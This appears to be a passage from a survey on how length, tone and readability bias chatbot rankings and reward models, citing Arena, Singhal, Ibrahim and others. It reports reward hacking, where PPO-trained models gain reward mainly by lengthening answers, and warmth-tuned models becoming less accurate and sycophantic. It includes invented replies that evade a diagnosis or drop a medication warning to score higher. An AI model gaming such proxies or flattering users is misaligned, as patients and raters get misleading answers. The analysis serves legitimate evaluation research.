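The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied for sixth place with much larger models before the correction and dropped the most after it. On hard prompts, GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 2nd to a tie for first.

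Controlling for formatting helped Claude 3 Opus far more than controlling for length, although length has the larger coefficient. How far a model moves depends on both the coefficient and how unusual its answers are. Opus probably used much less formatting than its rivals but wrote only slightly shorter answers.

Scale AI found similar shifts a year later with a different website, newer models and controls for length, formatting and loading time. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the longest answers. Controlling for length alone moved Pro from 1st to 4th and Flash from 5th to 10th, and put GPT-5 Chat in a tie for first place.

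Chatbot Arena still uses style control. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports style-controlled overall scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena set its search leaderboard to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently and Arena wanted to study the difference first. This exception suggests that style control was already the default for ordinary chat.

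In May 2026, Arena extended the same technique to two other biases. It had begun turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, and voters favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena added a term for each effect to its text, vision, search and document leaderboards.

A longer answer may have an advantage because of what it contains, so removing the effect of length could also remove real differences in quality. Arena can remove the effect of an answer's position on the screen without this loss, because position is unrelated to quality.

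### When equal length hides quality

Suppose that voters care only about useful content and are indifferent to length. Let the content of an answer be *c* = λℓ + *s*, where ℓ is its length, λ is the content that each unit of length usually adds, and *s* is any content beyond what its length would predict. If κ is the weight voters give to content, the difference in the exponent of the Bradley–Terry model is

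$$\kappa(c_A - c_B) = \kappa\lambda(\ell_A - \ell_B) + \kappa(s_A - s_B)$$

Style control estimates the first term as the effect of length and the second as the difference in strength between the models. If a model covers more causes of a liver result because it writes more, it gets no credit for the extra causes. It gets credit only for covering more causes in the same number of words, which no voter in this example cares about.

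People may prefer longer answers for their content or for length itself. The length coefficient would be positive in either case, so the coefficient alone does not distinguish between them. Controlling for length makes the comparison between models fairer if length is a confounder that distorts it, but removes part of what the comparison should measure if length is a mediator, through which a better model earns its votes.

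In the version of *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* now on Arena's site, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge that writing out the steps for a reasoning question, for example, can make an answer both longer and better. They also planned randomised trials of length and formatting, since their analysis could use only the answers that models happened to write.

The loading-time control on Scale AI's leaderboard has the same weakness. Applied alone, it moved the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd to 7th and the ordinary version from 2nd to 4th. If the extra seconds improved the answers to hard questions, part of that drop penalizes the model for giving better answers.

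A style-controlled score estimates how a model would do against rivals whose answers had the same length and formatting. It doesn't predict how the model would do if its developer told it to write less, because the model might drop useful content along with the padding.

### Training a model on length

Developers also train models on rewards that correlate with length, often without intending to. Singhal and colleagues studied this with Llama-7B models already fine-tuned to follow instructions. They trained separate reward models on WebGPT (human judgements of long answers to general questions), Stack (upvotes on technical answers) and RLCD (automatically generated preferences about conversations). They then optimised a language model against each reward model using PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm at the time.

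Training raised both rewards and answer length on all three datasets. To see how much of the reward gain came without extra length, the researchers sorted answers from before and after training into bands 20 tokens wide and compared average rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained.

They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. The reward was 1 − |length/*L* − 1|, which is highest when an answer's length equals the target *L*. For WebGPT, *L* was 156 tokens, so an answer of 118 tokens scored 0.76. For comparison, they also had the original model write eight answers and kept the longest, which is best-of-n with length as the proxy.

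| Dataset | Average tokens, before and after PPO | Share of reward gain at equal length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length formula | Win rate, longest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | **56%** | 48% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | **59%** | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | **64%** | 52% |

The win rates are against the original model. A developer would have done about as well by rewarding a target length as by paying for thousands of preference labels and training a reward model on them.

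The 2% figure for WebGPT is uncertain because training lengthened the answers so much that few length bands held answers from both before and after. In a second run, a stronger penalty kept the model closer to its original behaviour, and 15% of the gain remained at equal length. Like style control, the measure also attributes to length any gain from content that the longer answers added.

Twelve simulated annotators built on OpenAI's models chose the winners, and Singhal and colleagues warn that such judges may be biased towards longer answers. Such a bias couldn't fully explain the results, however. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56%. Training on length must have changed something else about the model's answers that raised its win rate.

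The researchers suspect that the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, explains this result. A model can reach a target length by repeating itself, but repetition takes it far from that behaviour, so the penalty may have pushed it towards more descriptive answers. When they removed the penalty, the answers got longer, but the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. In these experiments, training on a crude proxy worked better than selecting on it, at least when models judged the answers.

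Length predicted the reward models' scores better than it predicted the preferences in their training data. The preferred answer was longer in only 56% of the WebGPT pairs, but the reward model's scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among answers to the same prompt. If scores and lengths were jointly normal, the highest of eight scores would average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, so the answer with that score would be about one standard deviation longer than average (0.72 × 1.42 = 1.02).

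Singhal and colleagues traced the exaggeration to how the reward models learned. On most pairs, the models gave the two answers nearly equal scores throughout training. When their predictions were confident, they usually scored the longer answer higher, even when those predictions were wrong. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and the models learned little else from many of the pairs.

### How the effect changes with length

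Later work confirmed that reward models favour longer answers but revised the shape of the relationship between length and reward. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained reward models based on Qwen2.5 on a dataset of conversations from the AI company Anthropic. People had preferred the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The larger reward model scored the preferred answer higher in 80% of the pairs where people had preferred the longer answer, but in only 59% of the pairs where they had preferred the shorter one.

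The researchers then trained a small network to predict reward from length alone, without assuming a linear relationship. For answers below 100 tokens, the reward rose almost linearly with length. Between 100 and 200 tokens, it rose more slowly and less regularly. Above 200 tokens, the researchers could not distinguish the relationship from noise.

Gao and colleagues worried about a reward model that scores longer answers higher without limit. A reward that levels off is less dangerous, because a language model gets no extra reward for writing 800 tokens instead of 400. A single average correlation with length can also mislead when the reward levels off, because it is too low for short answers and too high for long ones.

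In Zhao and colleagues' reward models, length made a large difference between 50 and 100 tokens but no detectable difference between 500 and 1,000. The length feature in Arena's style control treats these two pairs the same, because one answer is twice as long as the other in both. If Arena's voters respond to length as the reward models do, style control may overcorrect some comparisons.

The curve comes from only one dataset, which probably contained few very long answers, because even the best-of-8 winners averaged only 170 tokens. The curve also shows reward models' scores, which may level off before people's approval does. Zhao and colleagues themselves doubt that human preferences should be independent of length, since people often have good reason to want detail.

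### Lawyers comparing longer and shorter work

The best evidence about expert raters comes from an experiment that changed the length of the outputs. In *JUDGMENTBENCH*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) recruited 51 lawyers to assess AI outputs on 30 realistic legal tasks, such as drafting a client email about the restrictions on a company before a merger closes. Eleven worked at two large American firms, and the other 40 came through the data company Snorkel AI. Their experience ranged from 3 to 35 years, with a median of 10.

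The researchers needed outputs whose relative quality they knew in advance, so they had Claude Opus 4.6 write every output and instructed it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. The model wrote 50 versions for each task and quality level. As a check, GPT-5.4 compared pairs of outputs. It preferred excellent outputs to good ones in 69 of 100 pairs, and good outputs to intermediate ones in 67 of 100. Some other methods gave clearer differences, but the researchers wanted comparisons that were not too easy.

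On each task, a lawyer saw one output at each level and either compared them in pairs or scored each one against a rubric, a checklist of criteria worth points. Lawyers comparing pairs picked the output intended to be at the higher level 66.9% of the time. Rubric scores ranked that output higher 54.2% of the time, with ties counting as half, and scoring took more than twice as long.

Length may partly explain why the comparisons succeeded. The higher-quality output was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, and excellent outputs were typically about twice as long as intermediate ones. Any preference for longer outputs would therefore have raised the lawyers' success rate. They didn't choose by length alone, or they would have picked the higher-quality output almost every time.

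To test this, Yang and colleagues brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 more comparisons. They kept each excellent output as it was and had Claude rewrite the lower-quality output to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. If the excellent output had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the target for the rewrite was 2,000. They still instructed Claude to write at good or intermediate quality.

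| Comparison | Judgements | Excellent output wins, original lengths | Excellent output wins, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 180 | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent and good | 120 | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All | 300 | **70.3%** | **43.7%** |

The overall drop was 26.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 11.3 to 41.1). After the reversal, the lawyers chose the output with the weaker instructions more often than the excellent one.

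### How much of the preference was length

Yang and colleagues used a simple symmetric model to divide the lawyers' original preference into two parts. *L* is the part that goes with length, and *Q* is the part that goes with every other difference between the outputs. Reversing the lengths changes the sign of *L* and leaves *Q* alone:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

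Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2*L* = 26.7 points, so *L* is 13.3 points. Adding them gives *Q* = 7.0 points. Length therefore accounted for 13.3 of the original 20.3-point advantage above chance, or about 66%. The model predicts that the excellent output would win 57% of comparisons if both outputs were the same length.

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only 12 lawyers. The confidence interval for length's share runs from about 44% to 94%, and it doesn't account for similarities between judgements on the same task. Even so, the interval for *Q*, from 0.7 to 13.2 points, is entirely above zero, so the lawyers probably responded to something besides length.

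The model also assumes that rewriting the weaker output changed only its length. That is hard to believe, because Claude may have used the extra words to cover more points or to repeat itself. The table shows how the answer would change in two hypothetical cases, measured by the rewriting's effect on the weaker output's win rate.

| Effect of rewriting, apart from length | *L* | *Q* | Length's share |
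|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the win rate by 5 points | 15.8 | 4.5 | 78% |
| None, as in the symmetric model | 13.3 | 7.0 | **66%** |
| Raises the win rate by 10 points | 8.3 | 12.0 | 41% |

Yang and colleagues warn against treating the whole 66% as bias. Good legal work often considers unusual cases and pays attention to detail, which takes words. Their instructions also tied quality to length, since an output cannot easily be more complete and more nuanced without being longer. Part of *L* may therefore be content that a good lawyer should value.

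Other results suggest that appearance mattered too. The higher-quality output won 64.0% of comparisons in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gap in length and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest gap, where it was at least 962 words longer. If each extra paragraph added value, the win rate should have risen more. The lawyers may have noticed which output was longer without caring by how much, though diminishing returns from extra content could produce the same pattern.

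The lawyers also decided quickly, taking a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison. That is enough time to read about 460 words at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute, but in half of the pairs one output was longer than the other by about 600 words or more. Each output appeared in two of a task's three comparisons, so a lawyer had some chance to get to know it, but many can't have read both outputs closely. Yang and colleagues accept that the lawyers may have been fast partly because they took shortcuts, such as favouring the longer output.

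The rubrics measure content more directly. When lawyers scored outputs of different quality levels on the same criterion, about three-quarters of the scores were ties. In the rest, the higher-quality output more often scored higher. The longer outputs therefore contained somewhat more of what the rubrics covered, but this difference was much smaller than the difference in length. When GPT-5.4 applied the same rubrics, higher-quality outputs earned more points for meeting criteria but also lost more for faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material. The rubrics may have missed qualities that experienced lawyers recognise but rarely write down, so they can't settle the question either.

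Researchers could test the effect of length more directly by padding an intermediate output without adding legal points, having a second lawyer confirm that the substance was unchanged, and repeating the comparison with the excellent output. Any votes the padded version gained would be due to its length alone.

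## Sentiment and tone

A program can count words exactly, but it can only estimate whether a text is positive. The estimate may reflect an answer's content, such as good or bad news, or its tone. These often differ, as when a doctor gives a grim diagnosis kindly. A ranking that does not separate them will favour answers that leave out bad news.

### How programs score sentiment

The simplest way to measure sentiment is with a word list. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) uses two. AFINN-111 gives each word a value from −5 to 5, while BING only marks words as positive or negative. To score an answer with a list like AFINN, a program looks up each word and adds the values.

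Suppose further tests show that the patient with the raised liver enzyme has hepatitis C. The first two answers below are possible replies. The third is for another patient, whose scan was clear. The word values are invented but use AFINN's scale.

| Answer | Scored words | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Your hepatitis C test is positive. The infection has damaged your liver and could cause cancer if you leave it untreated. | positive +2, infection −2, damaged −3, cancer −3 | −6 |
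| Great question! Lots of people get this result and feel fine, so stay hopeful and enjoy your week. | great +3, fine +2, hopeful +2, enjoy +2 | **+9** |
| The scan found no cancer and no damage to your liver. | cancer −3, damage −3 | −6 |

The list ranks the evasive reply 15 points above the accurate one. The only word that raises the accurate reply's score is "positive", which is bad news in this test result. The clear scan gets the same score as the diagnosis because the program ignores "no". Some programs reverse the value of a word that follows "no" or "not", which would correct the third score but not the first.

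A trained classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as positive or negative. It uses the surrounding words, so it should score "no cancer" as positive. It may still give an honest diagnosis a low score, because most texts about cancer and infection are negative.

Developers can also ask a language model to label the tone. They can tell it to ignore the subject and judge only the delivery, which a word list can't do.

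### Arena's sentiment control

In April 2025, Arena's researchers used a language model in this way to add tone to style control, their correction for length and formatting. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, describes the new features, which are the number of emojis and five levels of tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read each conversation and assigned one level to the chatbot's replies. "Very positive" meant extremely enthusiastic or cheerful, "neutral" meant calm and factual, and "very negative" meant angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive. The researchers instructed Gemini to ignore the user's messages and whether the subject was positive or negative. By these definitions, the hepatitis diagnosis is neutral and the evasive reply is very positive.

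The table shows how much weight each feature had in the votes, first with all the features in the model and then with only emojis and tone.

| Feature | All features | Emojis and tone only |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | **0.2381** | – |
| Headers | 0.0290 | – |
| Lists | 0.0201 | – |
| Bold | 0.0135 | – |
| Emoji count | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
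| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |

The length coefficient is more than eight times the one for a very positive tone, and the emoji coefficient is slightly below zero. Chen and colleagues had suspected that sentiment and emojis might be as influential as length and formatting. Adding length and formatting to the model reduces the coefficient for a positive tone by 44% and the one for a very positive tone by 32%, so positive answers were probably longer or more heavily formatted than others.

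Every conversation gets exactly one tone label, so the five tone coefficients are meaningful only relative to each other. The neutral coefficient is negative because neutral answers did worse than positive ones, not because they lost votes to answers with no tone.

Chen and colleagues also report win rates without correcting for length, formatting or model strength. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost more often than they won against every tone except negative. Even very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask for insults with prompts such as "Roast me".

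The coefficients imply a much smaller advantage for cheerfulness. If each one applies to a full change of label, a very positive answer would beat an otherwise similar neutral one in 51.4% of votes. If Arena normalised the labels, as it had normalised length, a full change of label would be more than one unit and the win rate would be higher, but still only about 52% if, say, 15% of answers were very positive and half were neutral. Most of the advantage in the raw 64% figure probably comes from other differences between the answers and between the models that wrote them.

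After the full correction, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the overall ranking, while Claude 3.7, whose style was more subdued, rose. Tone may explain only a small part of these changes, since the correction also adjusted for length.

### Whether tone causes the votes

As with length, the coefficients alone can't show whether cheerful answers won because of their tone. Chen and colleagues call their analysis observational and warn that positive answers may also be better ones.

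Tone often follows from content. A model that has fixed a user's program can report this cheerfully, while one that has failed has to apologise. A refusal that sounds dismissive may lose the vote simply because it doesn't help. Style control adjusts for each model's average strength, but not for the quality of each answer. If a model's cheerful answers are also its most successful ones, the estimated effect of tone will include the effect of their quality.

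The effect of sentiment also depends on the request. People probably prefer a cheerful answer when they ask for a birthday poem, but not when they ask for a roast. A single coefficient for sentiment averages over all requests, so it could be positive even if cheerfulness made no difference to how people rate answers about liver tests. A developer who made a chatbot more cheerful everywhere because of that average could gain votes on poems but none on medical questions.

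The coefficients are still useful for prediction, because votes are slightly easier to guess from tone, length and formatting together than from length and formatting alone. Showing that tone itself changes votes would take the same kind of experiment as for length, with one answer rewritten in several tones.

### How reward models pick up tone

Developers were training models towards positive sentiment before modern chatbots existed. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI used about 5,000 human comparisons to train GPT-2 to continue passages of text in a positive way. Positive sentiment was the goal of that task, but a chatbot's reward model can learn to favour it as a side effect of which responses raters choose.

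Christian and colleagues tested how ten open reward models, with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters, treat individual words. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as the answer, about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and about 256,000 for those built on Gemma. They then compared the scores with the word lists.

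Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. In eight of the ten models, the reward also rose more steeply with AFINN score among positive words than among negative ones, so these models distinguished pleasant words from delightful ones better than bad words from terrible ones. As a hypothetical example, if each AFINN point added 1 to the reward above zero but only 0.4 below it, moving from +1 to +4 would add 3, while moving from −4 to −1 would add only 1.2.

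When the question asked for "the worst thing ever", negative words scored higher, so the reward models had not simply learned that positive words are better. On average, the slope was also steeper on the negative side, although only five of the ten models showed this difference. Christian and colleagues suggest that asking raters to pick the better response, never the worse one, may make reward models less sensitive to differences among negative words. That would be a problem for developers who rely on reward models to steer chatbots away from harmful answers.

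Because this test uses one-word answers, it can't show how reward models weigh tone against accuracy in a full answer. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied whole conversations, using an Anthropic dataset of 160,800 pairs that developers use to make models helpful and harmless. GPT-4 Turbo labelled each text for 19 features. Two were the intended values, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were ones a reward model might learn by accident. A regression then estimated how much each feature added to the reward among texts with the same prompt, holding the other features constant.

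Revel and colleagues compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, only one of which was trained on this dataset. The coefficient for harmlessness was 2.09 in that model, whose rewards ranged from −8.5 to 6.2, and −0.85 in the other. The coefficient for eloquence was lower in the model trained on the dataset, at 0.81 compared with 1.40, but eloquence and sentiment were still among the five features that contributed most to its rewards. Training on human choices can therefore weaken a surface feature's influence without removing it.

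This regression has the same weakness as Arena's, but Revel and colleagues also changed the texts. They had Mistral 7B, a small language model, reword a random 1% of the pairs, changing the style but keeping the meaning. They concentrated on texts whose helpfulness and harmlessness labels stayed the same. The reward model agreed with the human choice in 74% of pairs before the rewording and 71% after.

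Of the five features tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model switched to the wrong answer rose by 13% when the preferred answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected answer became more positive. These effects are small. A 13% increase in the odds turns a 10% chance of a switch into about 11.2%.

Tone probably matters most when two answers are otherwise hard to tell apart. GPT-4 Turbo labelled 73% of the pairs as having no overall difference in helpfulness and harmlessness, and the reward model often gave both answers similar scores, so a slight change in wording could reverse their order. Some labels may also change if a different language model assigns them, so the estimates depend partly on which model is used.

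### Weak features in combination

Tone could matter more in combination with other features, even if its influence alone is small. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) examined this possibility with the same Anthropic dataset. The answers people chose averaged 956 characters, and the ones they rejected averaged 940. Being chosen had a correlation of 0.017 with sentiment and −0.007 with politeness markers. In the straight-line model of selection, picking the most positive of 16 answers would therefore raise approval by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

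These correlations may understate the effect of tone within a pair, because they appear to pool answers to very different prompts. Two replies about alcohol dependence may both score as negative because of their subject, even if one is much kinder than the other. The sentiment scores also clustered near −1 and +1, so they do little to distinguish one cheerful answer from another.

Oprea and Bâra conclude that length, sentiment and politeness have weak effects separately but can amplify bias together. Their main experiment doesn't test this claim because it didn't include sentiment or politeness. They gave a reward model four extra features (toxicity, length, refusal and similarity to the prompt) and raised the share of pairs it ranked correctly from 72% to 83%. Toxicity, the most useful single feature, raised it only to 78%, so combining the features did help.

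A reward model amplifies a feature when the feature influences the reward more than it influences people's choices, as Singhal and colleagues found for length. Better predictions are also not evidence that this happens with tone. Testing for it would require comparing the two effects on the same pairs of answers, then checking whether the reward model exaggerates the effect of tone more when the answers are also long or polite.

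### Changing the tone of an answer

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, changed the tone of answers while keeping the facts the same. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a chatbot. Each person saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and could check them online. Half the design used neutral answers. For the other half, a language model rewrote those answers with emotional words and emojis, and the researchers added the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing offer to explore the topic further.

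People agreed with the chatbot's wrong answers more often when its style was warm. Both versions gave the same facts, so the style must have made the difference. However, the warm style combined emojis and friendly wording with a greeting and a closing offer, which probably made the answers longer. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes had the effect, or whether the extra length did. Participants also found the neutral chatbot fairly warm, so the experiment didn't test warm answers against cold ones.

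The study also measured agreement rather than approval. A person may accept an answer without thinking it is especially good, or enjoy a friendly answer and still reject it. The result is still worrying for anyone who uses human ratings to check a tone-based ranking, because a rater who believes a wrong answer is unlikely to mark it down for the error.

### Training models to be warmer

Training a model to change its tone may also change its factual accuracy. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this on five models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot messages from real conversations to be warmer while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They checked 50 of the rewritten messages against the originals, then fine-tuned the models on the full set.

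The warmth measure uses GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". A text scores higher if it is more likely after phrases like the first. Human raters confirmed that the trained models' outputs seemed warmer than those of the original models.

The warm models made more mistakes on all four tests, which covered medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. On questions without added personal details, training for warmth raised the error rate by an average of 7.43 percentage points, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's page on the study, most models reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, while a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

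The gap between warm and original models widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.24 points when the user admired or deferred to the model. Warm models were also more likely to agree with false beliefs users stated.

Several checks suggest that warmth caused the extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers (734 characters on average, compared with 877), but controlling for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points. The models also had not simply become less capable, since they did about as well as before on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, although the smallest lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.

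In their strongest check, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold versions of the same messages, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the original models' to 13 points below. If fine-tuning itself had caused the warm models' extra errors, the cold models should have shown a similar increase. Ibrahim and colleagues caution that the warm and cold messages may have differed in ways other than warmth, so the comparison doesn't isolate warmth completely.

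The researchers offer two possible explanations for the loss of accuracy. People often soften or avoid unwelcome truths when they want to be kind, so a model that learns to imitate warm language may learn this habit too. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training, and the fine-tuning may have strengthened that preference. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also used models from 2024 and fairly simple training, so newer chatbots with more elaborate training may not show the same loss.

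Telling a model to be warm, without training it to be, also increased errors, but less consistently. A developer who picks the warmest of 16 drafts changes neither the model nor its instructions, so this would lower accuracy only if warmer drafts were already more likely to be wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether they are. To find out, the developer could have doctors check a random sample of drafts for accuracy, then compare the error rates of the warm and neutral ones.

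## Readability and formatting

Plain wording and a clear layout can make an answer easier to use, so a developer has a better reason to reward them than to reward length or cheerfulness. But programs measure these qualities by counting syllables, full stops and formatting marks, and a model can change all the counts without making an answer clearer.

### The Flesch formula

The reading-ease scores of the four liver answers came from the best-known readability formula, Flesch Reading Ease, which Rudolf Flesch published in 1948:

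$$206.835 - 1.015\left(\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}}\right) - 84.6\left(\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}\right)$$

Text that scores 90 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale suits an 11-year-old, and text that scores 30 suits a college student. Making every sentence one word longer lowers the score by about one point, while adding a syllable to one word in ten lowers it by 8.5. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level uses the same two ratios, words per sentence and syllables per word, with different weights to estimate the American school grade a reader needs.

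Suppose the patient with the raised liver enzyme takes a statin, a medicine that lowers cholesterol, and asks whether to stop taking it. These replies are invented.

| Version | Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | You can keep taking your statin while we investigate the raised enzyme, unless you develop jaundice or dark urine, in which case you should stop immediately and telephone the clinic. | 30 | 1 | 48 | 41 |
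| Warning dropped | You can keep taking your statin. We will look into the raised enzyme. | 13 | 2 | 17 | **90** |
| Warning kept | You can keep taking your statin. We will look into the raised enzyme. If you get jaundice or dark urine, stop the statin and call the clinic. | 27 | 3 | 35 | 88 |

The original scores 206.8 − 30.5 − 135.4, or 41. Splitting it into short sentences and dropping the warning more than doubles the score, but a patient who turns yellow would no longer know to stop the medicine. The version that keeps the warning is nearly as easy to read and ranks second only because its last sentence has 14 words. A developer who shows the highest-scoring draft would therefore choose the unsafe one.

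### How well formulas match readers

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers, written by experts and by GPT-3. The Flesch–Kincaid grade level, the measure researchers on plain-language summaries use most, correlated at only 0.16 with the ratings. Flesch Reading Ease reached 0.29. Dale–Chall, which counts words that are not on a list of words most American fourth-graders know, was the best formula at 0.37. Five language models that rated the same summaries did better than every formula, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56.

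In the straight-line model of selection, picking the best of 16 drafts by Flesch–Kincaid grade would make the chosen draft 0.28 standard deviations easier to read, compared with 0.99 for the best model judge. These estimates are rough because they come from only 60 summaries. Even if the summaries were independent, the 95% interval around the Flesch–Kincaid correlation of 0.16 would run from about −0.10 to 0.40.

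One of the summaries describes a breath test for acute respiratory distress syndrome. Readers rated the summary 4.05 out of 5 for reading ease, while most of the formulas put it at college level or above. The disease's name has many syllables, which makes the text score as harder to read. The writer helps readers by explaining that it is a very serious lung disease, but no formula accounts for explanations.

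*Readability Reconsidered* (Belem, Glenn and colleagues, 2025) tested many more measures on five English datasets. It used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of text pairs that a measure puts in the right order minus the share it puts in the wrong order. Without ties, a correlation of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs are in the right order. The table compares Flesch Reading Ease, a count of difficult words (the best of the simple measures), and a Llama 3.3 model's judgment of each text's school level. Positive numbers mean agreement with the human labels.

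| Dataset | Texts | Flesch Reading Ease | Difficult words | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of scientific papers | 180 | 0.32 | 0.26 | **0.57** |
| Literary and informational excerpts | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.40 | **0.50** |
| Explanations by GPT-4 | 897 | 0.35 | 0.45 | **0.49** |
| Explanations chosen by hand | 117 | 0.58 | 0.46 | **0.73** |
| School science lessons | 2,295 | 0.36 | 0.48 | **0.60** |

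Belem and colleagues also ranked the measures on each dataset and averaged the ranks. Three ways of using the model judge had average ranks between 2.4 and 3.2, compared with 8.6 for the count of difficult words and 11.8 for Flesch Reading Ease. The judge's advantage was smallest on GPT-4's explanations, the texts most like a chatbot's answers, where it barely beat the word count.

The scientific summaries are labeled with the level the writer was aiming for and the science lessons with school grades, so neither dataset records readers' opinions. The texts also vary far more in difficulty than 16 drafts of one answer would, so the correlations would probably be lower when a developer chooses between drafts.

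To find out what readers respond to, Belem and colleagues sorted the reasons people gave for 90 of their ratings. People mentioned wording most often. They also considered whether a topic belonged in high school or at university, and they often called a text elementary because it used examples or analogies. None of the formulas measures the level of a topic or the use of examples and analogies.

A model trained to rate clarity, grammar and sentence structure had the worst average rank of all the measures, 21.0, while a related model trained to rate how much expertise a text demands averaged 4.2. Belem and colleagues suggest that nearly all the texts were clear and grammatical, so the first model gave most of them the same score. Most chatbot answers are fluent too, so their difficulty may depend mainly on how much the reader has to know already.

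People also judged GPT-4's longer explanations to be harder, with a correlation of 0.46 between word count and difficulty. A developer who rewards both length and readability is therefore probably rewarding conflicting features.

### When two measures point in opposite directions

Readability formulas and language models can disagree about whether writing is becoming easier or harder to read. Rangarajan and Krishnan (2026), in *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act*, applied both to the abstracts of 24,772 papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Between 1987 and 2024, the average Flesch score fell from about 24 to about 13, and the other 14 formulas also showed declining readability. Readability ratings from six language models, each tried with three prompts, stayed roughly flat until 2022 and then rose.

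A fall of 11 points takes only 0.13 more syllables per word, or about 20 extra syllables in a 150-word abstract. A few new technical terms could account for the fall. Specialists who use those terms every day might not find the abstract any harder to read.

Rangarajan and Krishnan think the model judges are at fault, because they may give high scores to the smooth style of AI writing assistants, which became widely available in late 2022, and too little weight to long words and sentences. This is plausible, but no people rated the abstracts, so the study can't show which measure is right. Cachola and colleagues found that model judges' ratings matched people's ratings better than the formulas did. This is a reason to trust the judges, and it contradicts Rangarajan and Krishnan's claim that their result replicates Cachola and colleagues' main finding.

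However, that evidence came from summaries written by people and by GPT-3. A judge that does well on those summaries may do worse on text polished by a newer model. Only new human ratings, preferably from both specialists and non-specialists, could settle the question.

The disagreement matters in practice because Rangarajan and Krishnan want NeurIPS to set a readability threshold. Authors whose abstracts fell below it on Flesch score, sentence length or sentence complexity would get a warning in the first year and have to revise in later years, although they could defend specialist vocabulary in writing. The conference would consider the policy a success if the average Flesch score rose by five points, which authors could achieve by cutting their average sentence from 25 words to 20 without explaining any terms. Rangarajan and Krishnan also recommend adding human judgements to the threshold,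 but their success criterion uses only the Flesch score.

### Rewarding a level instead of a high score

If the reward is the Flesch score itself, a model can keep raising it by using ever shorter words and sentences. Ribeiro, Bansal and Dreyer (2023), in *Generating Summaries with Controllable Readability Levels*, rewarded closeness to a requested score instead. If a summary scores *r* and the request was for *t*, the reward is

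$$e^{-(r-t)^2/200}$$

A summary that hits the target scores 1, one that misses by 10 points scores 0.61, and one that misses by 30 scores 0.01. With a target of 90, the statin reply scores 1.00 without the warning and 0.98 with it, so dropping the warning raises the score by only 0.02.

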